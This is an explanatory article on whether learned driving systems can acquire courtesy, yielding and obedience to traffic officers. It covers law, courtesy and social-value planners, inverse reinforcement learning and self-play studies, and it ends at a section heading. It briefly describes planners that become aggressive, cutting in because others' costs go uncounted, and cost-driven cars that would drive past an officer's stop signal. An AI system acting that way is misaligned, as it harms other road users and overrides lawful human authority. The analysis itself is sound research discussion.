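# Can learned driving systems acquire courtesy, yielding and respect for police and traffic authority?

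## What courtesy, yielding and obedience to officers ask of a driving system

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle. Some of these systems carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service of this kind in US cities and reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other systems assist a person who stays responsible for the car. Tesla sells one to private owners and warns them in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that its features need active supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous.

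Both rely heavily on machine learning. Engineers fit a program to recorded data or let it improve by trial and error, instead of writing out what the car should do in each situation. A learned driving policy is a program of this sort that turns what the car senses into a planned path or control commands. It is harder to settle whether such a policy can acquire the less formal side of driving than whether it can stop at a red light, because much of what drivers owe each other is not written in any statute, and some of it depends on a person standing in the road.

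### Three kinds of requirement

A written rule is a traffic requirement set by law or shown by a sign, signal or road marking, such as the duty to stop at a red light. An informal norm is an expectation that road users share and enforce among themselves. For example, where two lanes merge in slow traffic, each driver in the through lane lets one car in, and other drivers may object to those who don't. An authority instruction is a direction from a police officer or another authorised person, such as an officer raising an arm to stop cars at a junction where the lights have failed. It can override signs and signals.

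Both law and custom govern yielding, or giving way to another road user. Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty made in Vienna to align national traffic rules, a driver who must give way may not proceed if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. Because the rule covers only abrupt changes, a driver who pulls out and makes the car behind ease off the accelerator has complied with it but may still have been rude.

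The law gives little guidance on crowded lane changes, too. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, it forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap, so they usually rely on informal norms. Human drivers also break written rules in ways that keep traffic moving, for instance by crossing a solid white line to get past a car waiting to turn left. A car that follows the law rigidly can confuse people. The review's example is a car that waits a full three seconds at a stop sign while other drivers wonder why it isn't moving. Wang and colleagues add that they do not want automated cars to break the law.

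### When an officer waves a car through a red light

Here a written rule requires the car to stop and an instruction from an authority requires it to go. Under Article 6 of the Convention, road users must promptly obey officials who are directing traffic, and those instructions take precedence over signs, lights, markings and traffic regulations. Under Article 5, traffic lights prevail over signs that regulate priority, and signs, lights and markings all prevail over the general rules.

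US state codes reach the same result by making an exception to the duty to obey a signal. California's *Vehicle Code section 21462* requires drivers to obey the signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". It also makes exceptions for avoiding a collision and for other emergencies. Florida Statutes' *Obedience to and required traffic control devices* (2025) also has an exception for police officers, and Texas statutes extend theirs to traffic officers and escort flaggers.

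Unlike an officer's instruction, an informal norm does not legally override a written rule, even if most drivers follow the norm. It would therefore be a mistake for a developer to treat courtesy and police instructions as the same kind of flexible exception. A car may lawfully drive through a red light when an officer signals it to, but it generally may not cross a solid line to be helpful.

Deciding who counts as an authority is harder. The Convention requires officials to be easy to identify at a distance, day and night. The provisions in the California Highway Patrol's *The Objectives of Traffic Direction* (2019) cover a uniformed peace officer on duty, a worker directing traffic at roadworks, and a pattern of cones or flares with no person beside it. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Obedience Required to Police Officers and to School Crossing Guards*, a crossing guard has authority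 when stopping cars for a pedestrian in a school crosswalk or, if properly trained, when directing traffic in a school crossing zone. A policy that learned only to obey people in police uniforms would miss several of these.

The Convention recommends three gestures for national law, all meaning stop: an arm raised upright, an arm or arms stretched out horizontally, and a swinging red light. It recommends no form for the wave that sends a car through a red light, so a system has to work out what the wave means from how officers actually gesture.

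### Four abilities, and what a road test can measure

To acquire a norm, a driving system has to recognise the situation, link it to the behaviour people expect, rank that expectation against its other duties, and follow it until it expires or someone lifts it.

A driving system must rely on cues to recognize when to yield or obey an officer. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which automated cars stopped in the wrong place or mishandled interactions with people, lists uniforms, hand gestures, flashing lights, barricades and custom signs. The system must also distinguish an officer directing traffic from one walking back to a patrol car. At a merge, the cue may only be another car driving close to the lane marking.

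A system that recognises a gesture correctly must still decide how to respond. Under the Convention, a raised arm means stop, except for drivers who can no longer stop safely or are already in the junction, so two cars ten metres apart may have to respond differently to the same gesture. In the merging example, people expect a driver to let in one car. A policy that lets in five has learned to yield, but the drivers behind it are unlikely to consider that courteous.

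A driving system must rank an officer's directions against a red light when the two conflict, and the law settles the simple case. Hogan's news article *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, about a recall that partly concerned officer-controlled intersections, raises harder cases. The person waving the car through may not be an officer, or the police may send a robotaxi down a detour that ends on a highway where it isn't permitted to drive.

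A driving system must keep following an instruction after the gesture that gave it has ended. Under the Convention, an official who orders traffic to stop with outstretched arms may then lower them, and the order stays in force. A system that reacts only to what its cameras show at that instant would set off again. Hogan raises the related case of a car that loses sight of the person directing traffic. A traffic break requires the same ability for longer, as patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow or hold the traffic behind them, and everyone must stay back until it ends, even though the road ahead is empty.

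It can be hard for a bystander to tell which ability has failed, or whether any has. Many systems have a fallback, called a minimal risk condition, in which the car slows, pulls over or stops, and switches on its hazard lights when the system cannot continue safely. A car standing still in front of an officer may be obeying, or it may have recognised nothing and stopped because the system was uncertain. A bystander can tell the two apart only when the officer waves the car on.

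A driving system can behave in line with a norm without representing it as a norm. For example, a policy that has met officer-controlled junctions only from the middle of a queue can learn to copy the car in front. It will then stop and go as the officer wishes without responding to the officer. At the head of the queue, with no car to copy, it may no longer do so. Researchers call this fault causal confusion. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by the blogger qwagrox, gives a standard example, in which a network learns to brake whenever the brake lights ahead come on, although the drivers in its training data were often braking for a red traffic light further on.

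A policy represents a norm if something inside it stands for the officer's instruction, or the merging driver's claim to a gap, and if its driving changes when that instruction or claim changes but not when only irrelevant details do. To test this, researchers would have to alter one cue at a time or examine the network's internal workings. Road tests measure only behaviour, as would IEEE P3474, a draft standard that, according to Tandon and colleagues, pairs typical encounters between people and vehicles with metrics for how understandable and predictable the vehicle is. Behavioural evidence may be enough for ordinary traffic, where what the network encodes doesn't matter to people at a crossing. It is weaker evidence about unusual scenes, where a policy that relies on a cue that usually accompanies the norm is most likely to fail.

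### Ways of training a driving policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. For each recorded moment, engineers compare the path the policy outputs with the path the human took, then adjust the policy to reduce the difference. The method is very attractive for informal norms because nobody has to write down when to let another car in. But the policy reproduces drivers' habits, including tailgating, about as often as they occur in the recordings, and it learns little about scenes that rarely appear there. Tandon and colleagues count authority-driven scenes among these rare ones.

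In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, collects rewards and penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It becomes courteous if the reward favours courtesy. Engineers can arrange this directly by adding a courtesy term or a social value orientation, both of which give weight to another driver's interests in the car's calculation. The reward can also favour courtesy indirectly, because rudeness leads to collisions and blocked lanes.

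Self-play is reinforcement learning in a simulator where copies of the policy drive among each other. It provides unlimited practice at negotiation without any human data. However, the copies may settle on conventions that differ from those of human drivers, and the simulator has no police officers unless someone programs them in.

Testing courtesy in simulation depends heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. If engineers replay a recording, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the driving system does, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, so a driver who is given a gap can take it.

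Systems also differ in how engineers divide the work. In a modular system, perception software detects and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Each module may be a learned network, but engineers decide what information passes between them, so they can add a rule such as "an officer's stop signal outranks a green light". But if perception labels the officer as a pedestrian, the planner will treat the officer as one. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into a path or controls. Any detail in the image can then affect the driving, but engineers will struggle to find whether or where the network uses the officer's gesture.

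### What is known of the systems built by Wayve, Tesla and Waymo

Wayve, a British developer, has built its system around end-to-end learning. According to Fortune (2025), raw sensor data goes into a neural network, and deep-learning models handle the navigation from there. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a summary by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital of an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the system as working without high-definition maps and contrasts it with modular, hand-coded software. Both sources are outsiders' summaries, so they are good evidence for the general design but not for its details.

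Tesla once favoured separate, rules-based modules, according to Fortune, but has since moved to an end-to-end approach. In July 2025 Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it uses only cameras, with neural networks that learn from data gathered by its fleet of millions of cars. The self-driving paragraph of Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, adds that the company's own chips run the networks, but does not describe an architecture. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives the fullest account in a post on X, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) dates to 25 October 2025. As qwagrox quotes the post, training adjusts the whole network together, from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

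Elluswamy's first reason for that design applies directly to informal norms. He wrote that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. His example was a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, a trade-off that is obvious to a person but awkward to program. The argument is good for conduct that human drivers show every day, but weaker for authority instructions, which are rare in the data and have a legal ranking short enough to write down. It is unclear from the passages that qwagrox quotes whether Tesla places any hand-written check between the network and the wheels.

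Waymo has published more. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what Waymo calls the Waymo Foundation Model, versions of which run on its vehicles. One learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. Waymo built it with Google's Gemini and tuned it on driving data for scenes that need interpretation. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Because training signals run through the entire model, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* groups it with Tesla's and Wayve's. But the model also produces explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which other software can check.

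Waymo improves the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a second learned model, the Critic, flags poor driving. The simulator, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February as the Waymo World Model, is also learned and can generate camera and lidar images of events that never happened. Human driving once supplied most of the training data, but Waymo's autonomous miles now far exceed it, so the policy must increasingly learn any courtesy from rewards, corrections, or the human drivers that the cars' sensors record.

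People still design some parts of the system. Waymo's engineers chose the mix of sensors, the detailed maps and the explicit lists, and the company uses human judgment in deciding whether to release each new version of the software. The engineers also added a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer uses AI too, so it is partly learned and partly designed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, defended the caution to Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

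Waymo's August 2026 post illustrates the VLM's purpose with an officer giving hand signals at a collision. The VLM is too slow to control the car, so it gives "hints" to the faster software. Waymo does not explain in either post how much a hint can change a planned path, or how the checking layer treats a path that breaks a traffic law on an officer's orders. It also does not publish the rewards. In the examples Waymo gives, the Critic's targets are safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, none of which measures how much trouble the car's driving causes the people around it.

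## Theory: writing consideration for others into the objective

A planner typically scores candidate paths by adding up penalties for things such as delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars, then takes the path with the lowest total. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed that better planners were starting to make cars more aggressive. Earlier planners predicted where people would go and kept out of their way. Newer ones also predicted how people would react to the car, including whether a driver would brake if it cut in. Because the score included no penalty for inconveniencing that driver, cutting in often had the lowest total. The researchers proposed adding such a penalty and tested it on a research planner in simulation.

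### The courtesy term

The model has one automated car and one human driver. Each plans a short time ahead (one second in the simulations), carries out the first step and plans again. The car has access to the human's cost function, and the human simply makes the best response to whatever the car does. The car can therefore compute the human's response and the resulting cost to the human for every plan it considers.

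That cost alone would be a poor measure of rudeness. A driver stuck behind a lorry has high costs that the automated car did nothing to cause, and a planner penalised for them would become too cautious. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, which is the lowest cost the driver could have achieved in some alternative situation. They try three:

- the automated car is not on the road at all;
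- the car is there only to help, and does whatever suits the driver best;
- the car carries on as it was, for instance at its present speed.

The courtesy term is the driver's added cost over the baseline, with a floor at zero:

courtesy term = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the baseline)

Because of the floor, the car pays for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but earns nothing for leaving the driver better off. The researchers justify this by prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The full objective is then

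total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term

where λ, the courtesy weight, can be zero or any positive number. At zero the planner is purely selfish.

As the researchers raised λ in simulation, a car merging ahead of a human left a larger gap, until the human no longer had to brake. When the human was approaching faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At a left turn, it waited in the junction for the oncoming driver to pass.

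The three baselines gave the same answer in those scenes but not in another, where a human driver wants to turn right onto a road along which the automated car is coming from the left. If the car had carried on, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so under that baseline going first causes no extra inconvenience, and a courteous car goes first. Under either of the other baselines, it slows and lets the human in. The choice of baseline therefore determines what the other driver is entitled to expect, even before a weight is chosen. The carrying-on baseline happens to match the usual rule that a turning driver gives way to traffic already on the road, while the more generous ones leave that rule out.

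Courtesy to one person can be rudeness to another. In one scene, an obstacle blocked the lane of a car whose planner put a high weight on courtesy to a single human driver. The car reversed to block a third vehicle so that the human could get through undisturbed. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on a real road.

### What recorded lane changes reveal about courtesy

The same researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. This method infers the cost function a driver seems to have been minimising from how they drove. The researchers took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a US collection of vehicle paths filmed from buildings beside the road. They fitted the cost function to 100 of the lane changes and kept 53 for testing. They fitted it once with features for speed, comfort,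 distance to the target lane and safety, and once with the courtesy term added.

On the 53 test cases, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to those the human drivers had taken and left more room for the driver behind in the new lane. These test results are the main evidence because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, an extra term can be expected to improve the fit to the training data whether or not drivers are courteous.

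The drivers' courtesy is harder to measure. When the researchers added the courtesy term, the fitted weight on speed fell about a hundredfold and the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose by about as much. Shifts this large suggest that the terms overlap and that the data do not cleanly separate courtesy from other motives. For example, a driver may leave a wide gap out of consideration for the person behind or just to avoid being hit.

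### Social value orientation as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, started instead from social value orientation (SVO), which psychologists use to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. An angle φ sets the division:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° a driver counts only their own reward (egoistic), at 45° both rewards count equally (prosocial), and at 90° only the other's counts (altruistic). At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss. Psychological studies cited in the article classify roughly 40% of people as individualistic and 50% as prosocial, so a planner that treats everyone as selfish will often predict their behavior wrongly.

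Both drivers have an angle in this model, and each chooses the best response to the other. At a four-way stop, one can treat the first car to arrive as a leader and the next as a follower who reacts, but at a merge it is often unclear who leads. Schwarting and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither driver could do better by changing only their own. Finding it by letting the drivers revise their plans in turn could take too many rounds for a moving car, so the researchers rewrite the problem as a single optimisation that standard software can solve. They learn the rewards from NGSIM data by inverse reinforcement learning. Safety limits are constraints separate from the utility, so the planner may not violate them to gain speed or goodwill.

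The car estimates another driver's angle from how they drive. It computes the path a driver would take at each of a range of candidate angles, and favours the angles whose paths best match the one the driver is actually taking. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was uncertain while the cars were far apart, settled quickly near the true value once they began to compete for the same space, and drifted away again afterwards. The estimate is unreliable without this interaction because a driver with nobody nearby drives much the same way at any angle.

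The researchers tested the predictions on 92 recorded motorway merges. They compared them with those of a baseline model that plans each car alone and treats the others as obstacles keeping to their lanes. With the baseline's squared position error set at 1.0, the error was 0.947 for the game with selfish drivers, 0.821 for the game with the best fixed angle for each merge, and 0.753 for the game with continually updated angles. The article reports this last result as a 25% reduction in prediction error.

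Part of the 25% cut in squared error comes from modelling the merge as a game at all. Compared with the selfish game, the updated angles reduce the squared error by about a fifth. Because the errors are squared, a 25% cut means that the typical distance between predicted and actual positions falls by only about 13%. This is still a real improvement in how well a car can predict people, but the automated car's own considerate driving appears only in simulation. In one simulated left turn, for instance, it waits for two egoistic drivers and then uses the gap that an altruistic one opens.

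The angle also may not measure a lasting preference. In one recorded merge, the driver in the through lane at first looks egoistic and leaves no gap. A few seconds later the same driver drops back and looks prosocial, then closes up and looks egoistic again once the other car has merged. The angle here describes the manoeuvre at least as much as the person. *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses SVO to predict vehicle paths, assumes that preferences stay steady over short periods. This assumption may be good enough for predicting a few seconds ahead, but it is a weak basis for deciding in advance that a particular driver will yield.

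*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, raises two further objections. A single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own outcome, from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's. The utility also requires the car to know the other driver's reward, but that driver's goal is usually hidden. The paper argues that a driver can realistically consider only what they can infer about others, such as their safety and comfort. The second objection applies equally to the courtesy term, because its planner is given the human's cost function.

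### One merge worked through both formulas

In this made-up example, costs are in arbitrary units. If an automated car merges now, its own cost is 2 and the cost to a driver in the next lane rises from 1 to 5. If it waits, its own cost is 4 and the other driver's cost stays at 1.

With the courtesy term, and a baseline of 1 for the undisturbed driver, the totals are

merge now: 2 + λ × (5 − 1) = 2 + 4λ

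wait: 4 + λ × (1 − 1) = 4

Waiting is cheaper when 2 + 4λ is more than 4, so the car waits if λ exceeds 0.5.

For SVO, treat a reward as a cost with a minus sign in front. The utilities are

merge now: −2 cos φ − 5 sin φ

wait: −4 cos φ − 1 sin φ

Waiting gives the higher utility when 4 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, that is, when tan φ exceeds 0.5, which holds for angles from about 27° up to 90°. In both formulas, the car gives up 2 units to save the other driver 4 only if it weights the other driver's units more than half as much as its own.

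The formulas lead to different behaviour when the car can do the other driver a favour. Suppose that driver would also like to move into the car's lane. The car can brake early to make room, which has a cost of 4.8 for the car and lowers the other driver's cost from 1 to 0. An SVO planner does this when tan φ exceeds 0.8, or φ exceeds about 39°. A planner with the courtesy term and the carrying-on baseline never does, however large λ is, because the term is floored at zero and so doesn't reward improving on the baseline, and waiting has a lower cost for the car.

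If the baseline is instead a car that is there only to help, the other driver's best possible cost is 0, and making room becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.8. The floor then never applies, because the other driver cannot do better than the baseline. The courtesy term becomes the other driver's cost minus a constant, so the planner ranks its options exactly as an SVO planner with tan φ = λ would, provided both predict the same response from the other driver. The main difference between the two approaches is therefore whether a considerate car should only avoid making things worse or should also go out of its way to help.

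### A social target for mixed human data

Both research groups used inverse reinforcement learning to extract rewards or costs from human driving. The method's basic weakness is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If a recording shows a driver slowing at a junction and another car going first, the driver might have been polite, nervous or unsure of the gap, and a reward based on any of these explanations would reproduce the braking.

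Learning one reward from a mix of drivers makes this worse. If half the recorded drivers push through a gap and half hold back, a single reward has to account for opposite choices in the same situation. In the master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Koev argues that the learned reward tends to be an arbitrary average or to favour one group. Each group could have its own reward, but somebody must still decide which one the car should use.

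The thesis proposes to make that decision openly, by adding a regulariser, a penalty that steers a learning method towards one of the many answers that fit the data. The designer defines two scores. An individual score rewards progress, speed and arrival, and penalises collisions. A social score rises when the car slows near a junction to let approaching traffic through, falls when the car forces its neighbours to lose speed, and is zero when it is too far away to affect anyone. The designer then picks a target angle α and combines them:

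target = cos α × individual score + sin α × social score

The underlying method, IQ-Learn, learns how good each action is in each situation and recovers a reward from those values. During training, the regulariser penalises the average squared difference between the recovered reward and a scaled version of the target. The policy can therefore learn the mechanics of driving from everyone in the data, including rude drivers, while the target determines its social attitude.

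This measure differs slightly from SVO, although the formula looks the same, because its social part scores only what the car itself causes. Koev first tried the usual definition, the average reward of the other drivers, but it gave prosocial and altruistic demonstrators almost identical scores (12.16 and 12.24), since other drivers often do well whether a car is helping them or merely out of their way. The narrower definition put the two groups in the right order, at 0.68 and 1.76, though individual runs varied so much that the separation was still small.

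The main test used a simulated junction without signals. The training data mixed egoistic, prosocial and altruistic driving in equal parts, all of it produced by artificial drivers, because real recordings carry no label for what a driver intended. Changing only the target angle gave very different policies:

| Policy trained on the same mixed data | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
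| No social target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Egoistic target (0°) | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial target (45°) | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic target (90°) | 11% | 1% | 88% |

Changing the target clearly changes how the policy behaves. But these collision rates would be intolerable on a road, and the policy that counted only its effect on others avoided most collisions by hardly going anywhere. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a designer can choose between social attitudes present in the same data. The method remains untested on recordings of real drivers, whose motives nobody has labelled. The designer must also still write the social score by hand, and the one in the thesis counts only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists.

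### Who chooses the weight

Sun and colleagues say the courtesy weight is difficult to set. Fitting it to human driving produces a car about as courteous as the people in the data, which may not be what anyone wants. They suggest that designers could set it higher, particularly for cars with no passengers. Schwarting and colleagues would let the user set the angle, or let it change with the situation, for example to make the car more competitive during a merge. That would match their finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers around them, but those other drivers may resent such behavior.

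Koev treats the choice of angle as political. In the simulated junction, moving from the egoistic to the prosocial target reduced collisions by six percentage points and arrivals by nine. A passenger in a hurry might accept the egoistic policy, while a regulator would prefer the prosocial one. A delivery company under time pressure would have a reason to lower the angle, and a manufacturer might sell the result as a sport mode. Koev argues that an explicit angle at least lets outsiders see what the company chose and check the car's behaviour against it.

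However, the weight has meaning only relative to the units in which engineers measure each person's costs. In the worked merge, doubling every cost assigned to the other driver halves the threshold for λ from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing what happens on the road. A regulator that required an angle of at least 30° would therefore achieve little unless it also fixed how companies count delay, discomfort and risk for each road user. Observable behaviour, such as how often a car makes others brake hard, would probably be easier to regulate.

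The number of people affected also matters. The courtesy term in the 2018 experiments covers a single driver, and its inventors expected that being courteous to everyone at once would be difficult. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of congestion at bottlenecks, partly altruistic vehicles weigh their own delay against the marginal social cost, which is the extra delay that one more vehicle making the same choice adds to the whole system. This measure includes the delay to the queue behind when a vehicle lets a merging driver in, which a term covering only the merging driver would miss.

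### How courtesy varies by place

In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020), Wang, Sun and colleagues estimated how courteous drivers were at three roundabouts. Unlike the courtesy term, their measure compares what the other driver would probably have done alone with what that driver will probably do given the car's plan. A smaller difference means the car is more courteous. At each moment, they inferred whether self-interest, courtesy or a wish to make the other driver predictable best explained a person's driving.

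For drivers entering the roundabout, courtesy dominated 49% of the time at a US site with stop signs, 31% at a US site with yield signs and 14.4% at a German site with yield signs. The researchers attribute the difference between the two yield-sign sites to culture. However, the figures for those sites come from only 25 pairs of cars in the United States and 26 in Germany, at one roundabout in each country, so layout or traffic could also explain the difference. The type of sign appears to matter about as much as the country, since the two US sites differ by 18 percentage points and the two yield-sign sites by about 17.

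If this pattern holds up, a single weight for a whole fleet would be wrong in many places, and so might a single weight per country. The courteous action also depended on the car's position. In simulations of the US roundabout with stop signs, a courteous car braked to let the other through if it was behind or level with it, but sped up to clear the space sooner if it was already ahead. A policy that had only learned to slow down near other cars would get the second case wrong. On average, the courteous policy left more distance than the selfish one (10.3 metres against 8.7) and finished the encounter slightly faster.

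### Exploitation and the limits of a fixed weight

A car that reliably waits gives other drivers a reason not to make room. In the worked merge example, a driver who knows that λ exceeds 0.5 can close the gap without fear that the car will force its way in. Koev argues that where most vehicles are prosocial, the selfish minority could systematically take advantage of them. Koev's thesis does not test this, and the 2018 model cannot be used to test it because it assumes that the human responds to the car without trying to influence it. Researchers have since run an experiment with human participants on punishing drivers who bully a self-driving car.

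Estimating SVO is one possible defence. A car that recognises a competitive driver could stop expecting favours from that driver and offer fewer itself. But the estimate becomes reliable only once the two cars are interacting strongly, which leaves little time to change plans. The car could also penalise someone who had an ordinary reason to drive competitively for a few seconds.

The opposite failure is that both sides yield. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play 3,456 short games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, each trying to cross first without colliding. They estimated both players' SVO angles throughout. In the smoothest games, the two angles quickly reached a sum of about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other giving way. A lower sum meant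 that both were pushing ahead, and a higher sum meant that both were holding back. This suggests that no angle is courteous in itself, since a player at 70° coordinates well with a partner at 20° but badly with another at 70°.

The players also tended to give priority to whoever had the advantage in position and speed. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither imitation nor optimising a reward is enough to recover such norms, and that developers should state them explicitly. When they wrote the norms into the prompt, language models played the game better. This is encouraging, but a two-player game with keyboard controls is very different from driving in traffic.

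Drivers at a merge customarily let one car in, a norm that a planner may miss if it only weighs other drivers' interests. Suppose a through-lane car gives a merging driver's interests just enough weight to let that driver in. If the next merging driver is in the same situation, the calculation comes out the same, and the car lets that one in too. Counting the delay to the queue behind may eventually stop the car from yielding, but the number of drivers it lets in would then depend on the length of the queue. People stop at one because they are taking turns, and a planner can only take turns if it keeps track of who went last.

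### Why consideration does not produce obedience

Putting a weight on others' costs is a sensible place to start with informal norms, which concern other people's convenience, but it can fail to make a car obey an officer. Suppose an officer raises an arm to stop the car at a junction where no other traffic is in sight and, as before, going costs the car 2 and waiting costs it 4. Going doesn't change anyone else's cost, so the courtesy term is zero whatever its weight, and the car drives past the officer. An SVO planner also prefers to go at any angle between 0° and 90°.

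The courtesy term can also make the car disobey the officer. If the officer waves the car into the next lane ahead of a driver who will have to brake, the car faces the merge worked through above, and with a courtesy weight over 0.5 it stays in its lane.

Engineers could try to fix this by also penalising the car for ignoring the officer, but a long enough delay would still make it disobey. If ignoring the officer adds 10 to the car's total, the penalty for going is 12, and the car will obey until the penalty for waiting exceeds 12. Engineers could make the penalty for disobeying so large that nothing outweighs it, but the term would then be working as a rule. It would also not help the car recognise an officer or tell when an order ends.

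A constraint suits the purpose better. The SVO planner already handles safety limits as constraints, and a developer could treat an officer's order to stop the same way. An order to proceed through a red light is harder to handle, because it must lift the constraint to stop at the signal while keeping the one against hitting anyone. The planner therefore needs a ranking of rules and instructions, which no value of λ or φ supplies. The Delft regulariser is even further from providing one, because Koev deliberately made its social target a soft preference that the training data can partly override.

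A sophisticated planner could probably obey officers in most cases out of consideration alone, because officers direct traffic for other people's benefit. The officer at the empty junction may be holding the road for an ambulance that the car cannot see, and the planner could treat the raised arm as evidence that driving on would harm or delay someone. But such a car would stop only when it estimated that the officer had a good reason. The Vienna convention requires drivers to obey whether or not they agree.

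## Simulation: what policies pick up from human driving data and from self-play

Engineers can reward a driving policy directly for courtesy, but researchers who use self-play usually don't. They reward simulated cars for little more than arriving without a crash, then look at which conventions develop. Other researchers train policies on recorded human driving, which contains many unlabelled conventions. Policies trained either way yield some of the time, though often not for the reasons people do.

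### Road rules in a small simulated world

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, put small groups of simulated cars on a four-way junction, a stretch of motorway and pieces of real road maps. All the cars shared one policy. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with small deductions for jerky control and for the distance still to go. The stated objective was the total reward across all cars, which favours giving way whenever the other cars gain more reward than the yielding car loses.

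Each car sensed its surroundings through a simulated lidar, which measured the distance to the nearest object along a fan of rays up to 50 metres long. The car also received its own speed, the direction and distance of its goal, and the state of any traffic signal it faced. The researchers could worsen a car's perception by deleting some of the rays at random.

The simulated cars developed seven social behaviours, including stopping at signals, keeping to lanes and slowing down near pedestrians. At a junction taken from a real map, about 85% of the time the cars gave way to whoever had arrived first. They kept a safe distance from the car ahead 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in the dataset that supplied the map.

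A car alone in the simulator had no need to follow the signals, but cars obeyed them more often as the researchers added traffic and sensor noise. This makes sense, because a shared rule keeps cars safer when they can't see well enough to slip past each other.

Some of the conventions differed from human ones. The cars received the traffic signal only as a number, so the researchers had to watch each trained policy to learn which number it treated as red. On the one-way motorway, the faster cars moved to the right, whereas drivers in countries that drive on the right expect them on the left. Self-play led the cars to adopt conventions, but the simulator contained no information about which ones people use.

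### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the same basic idea on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They trained the policy without any human driving data. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, it drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving.

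The reward had more parts than in the earlier work. Cars earned reward for reaching waypoints, keeping to their lane and making progress, and lost it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing or crossing a stop line on red. Of these terms, only the collision penalty counted the trouble a car caused to others. The researchers also applied a small penalty for every moment that passed, but switched it off while a car stood still. This made the cars more willing to wait, so some of the policy's patience came from the design of the reward.

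Each car had its own randomly chosen weights for these terms, so the cars ranged from cautious drivers to a few that would drive against the flow of traffic. A car could observe the size, position, direction and speed of up to 20 nearby road users, along with lanes, road edges and signals. It could not observe another car's goal or weights, so it had to cope with drivers whose driving style it didn't know.

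The researchers saw cars carry out zipper merges (two lanes taking turns to enter one), negotiate junctions without signals and clear gridlock. In a separate test, an obstruction left only one of several motorway lanes open. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the leftmost lane got through only some of the time, but after 90 million km, every car got through without incident.

This is good evidence that the policy learned to merge, but weak evidence that it learned the norm of letting one car in, because the test recorded whether each car got past the obstruction but not in what order. Strict turn-taking would score the same as one lane pushing through while the other waited.

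Every car in Gigaflow also ran the same network, which makes other drivers' reactions easier to learn than they would be on a road. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents another self-play method, warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Some driving conventions can come from the map. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained in *TerraZero*, a self-play simulator from Applied Intuition, drove on the left in left-hand traffic without explicit supervision. But the simulator penalises driving against a lane's direction, so the map and the reward probably supplied most of this convention. Merging conventions can't come from the map in the same way, because it doesn't show which driver expects to be let in next.

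### Lane choice, stop lines and crosswalks in Tartu

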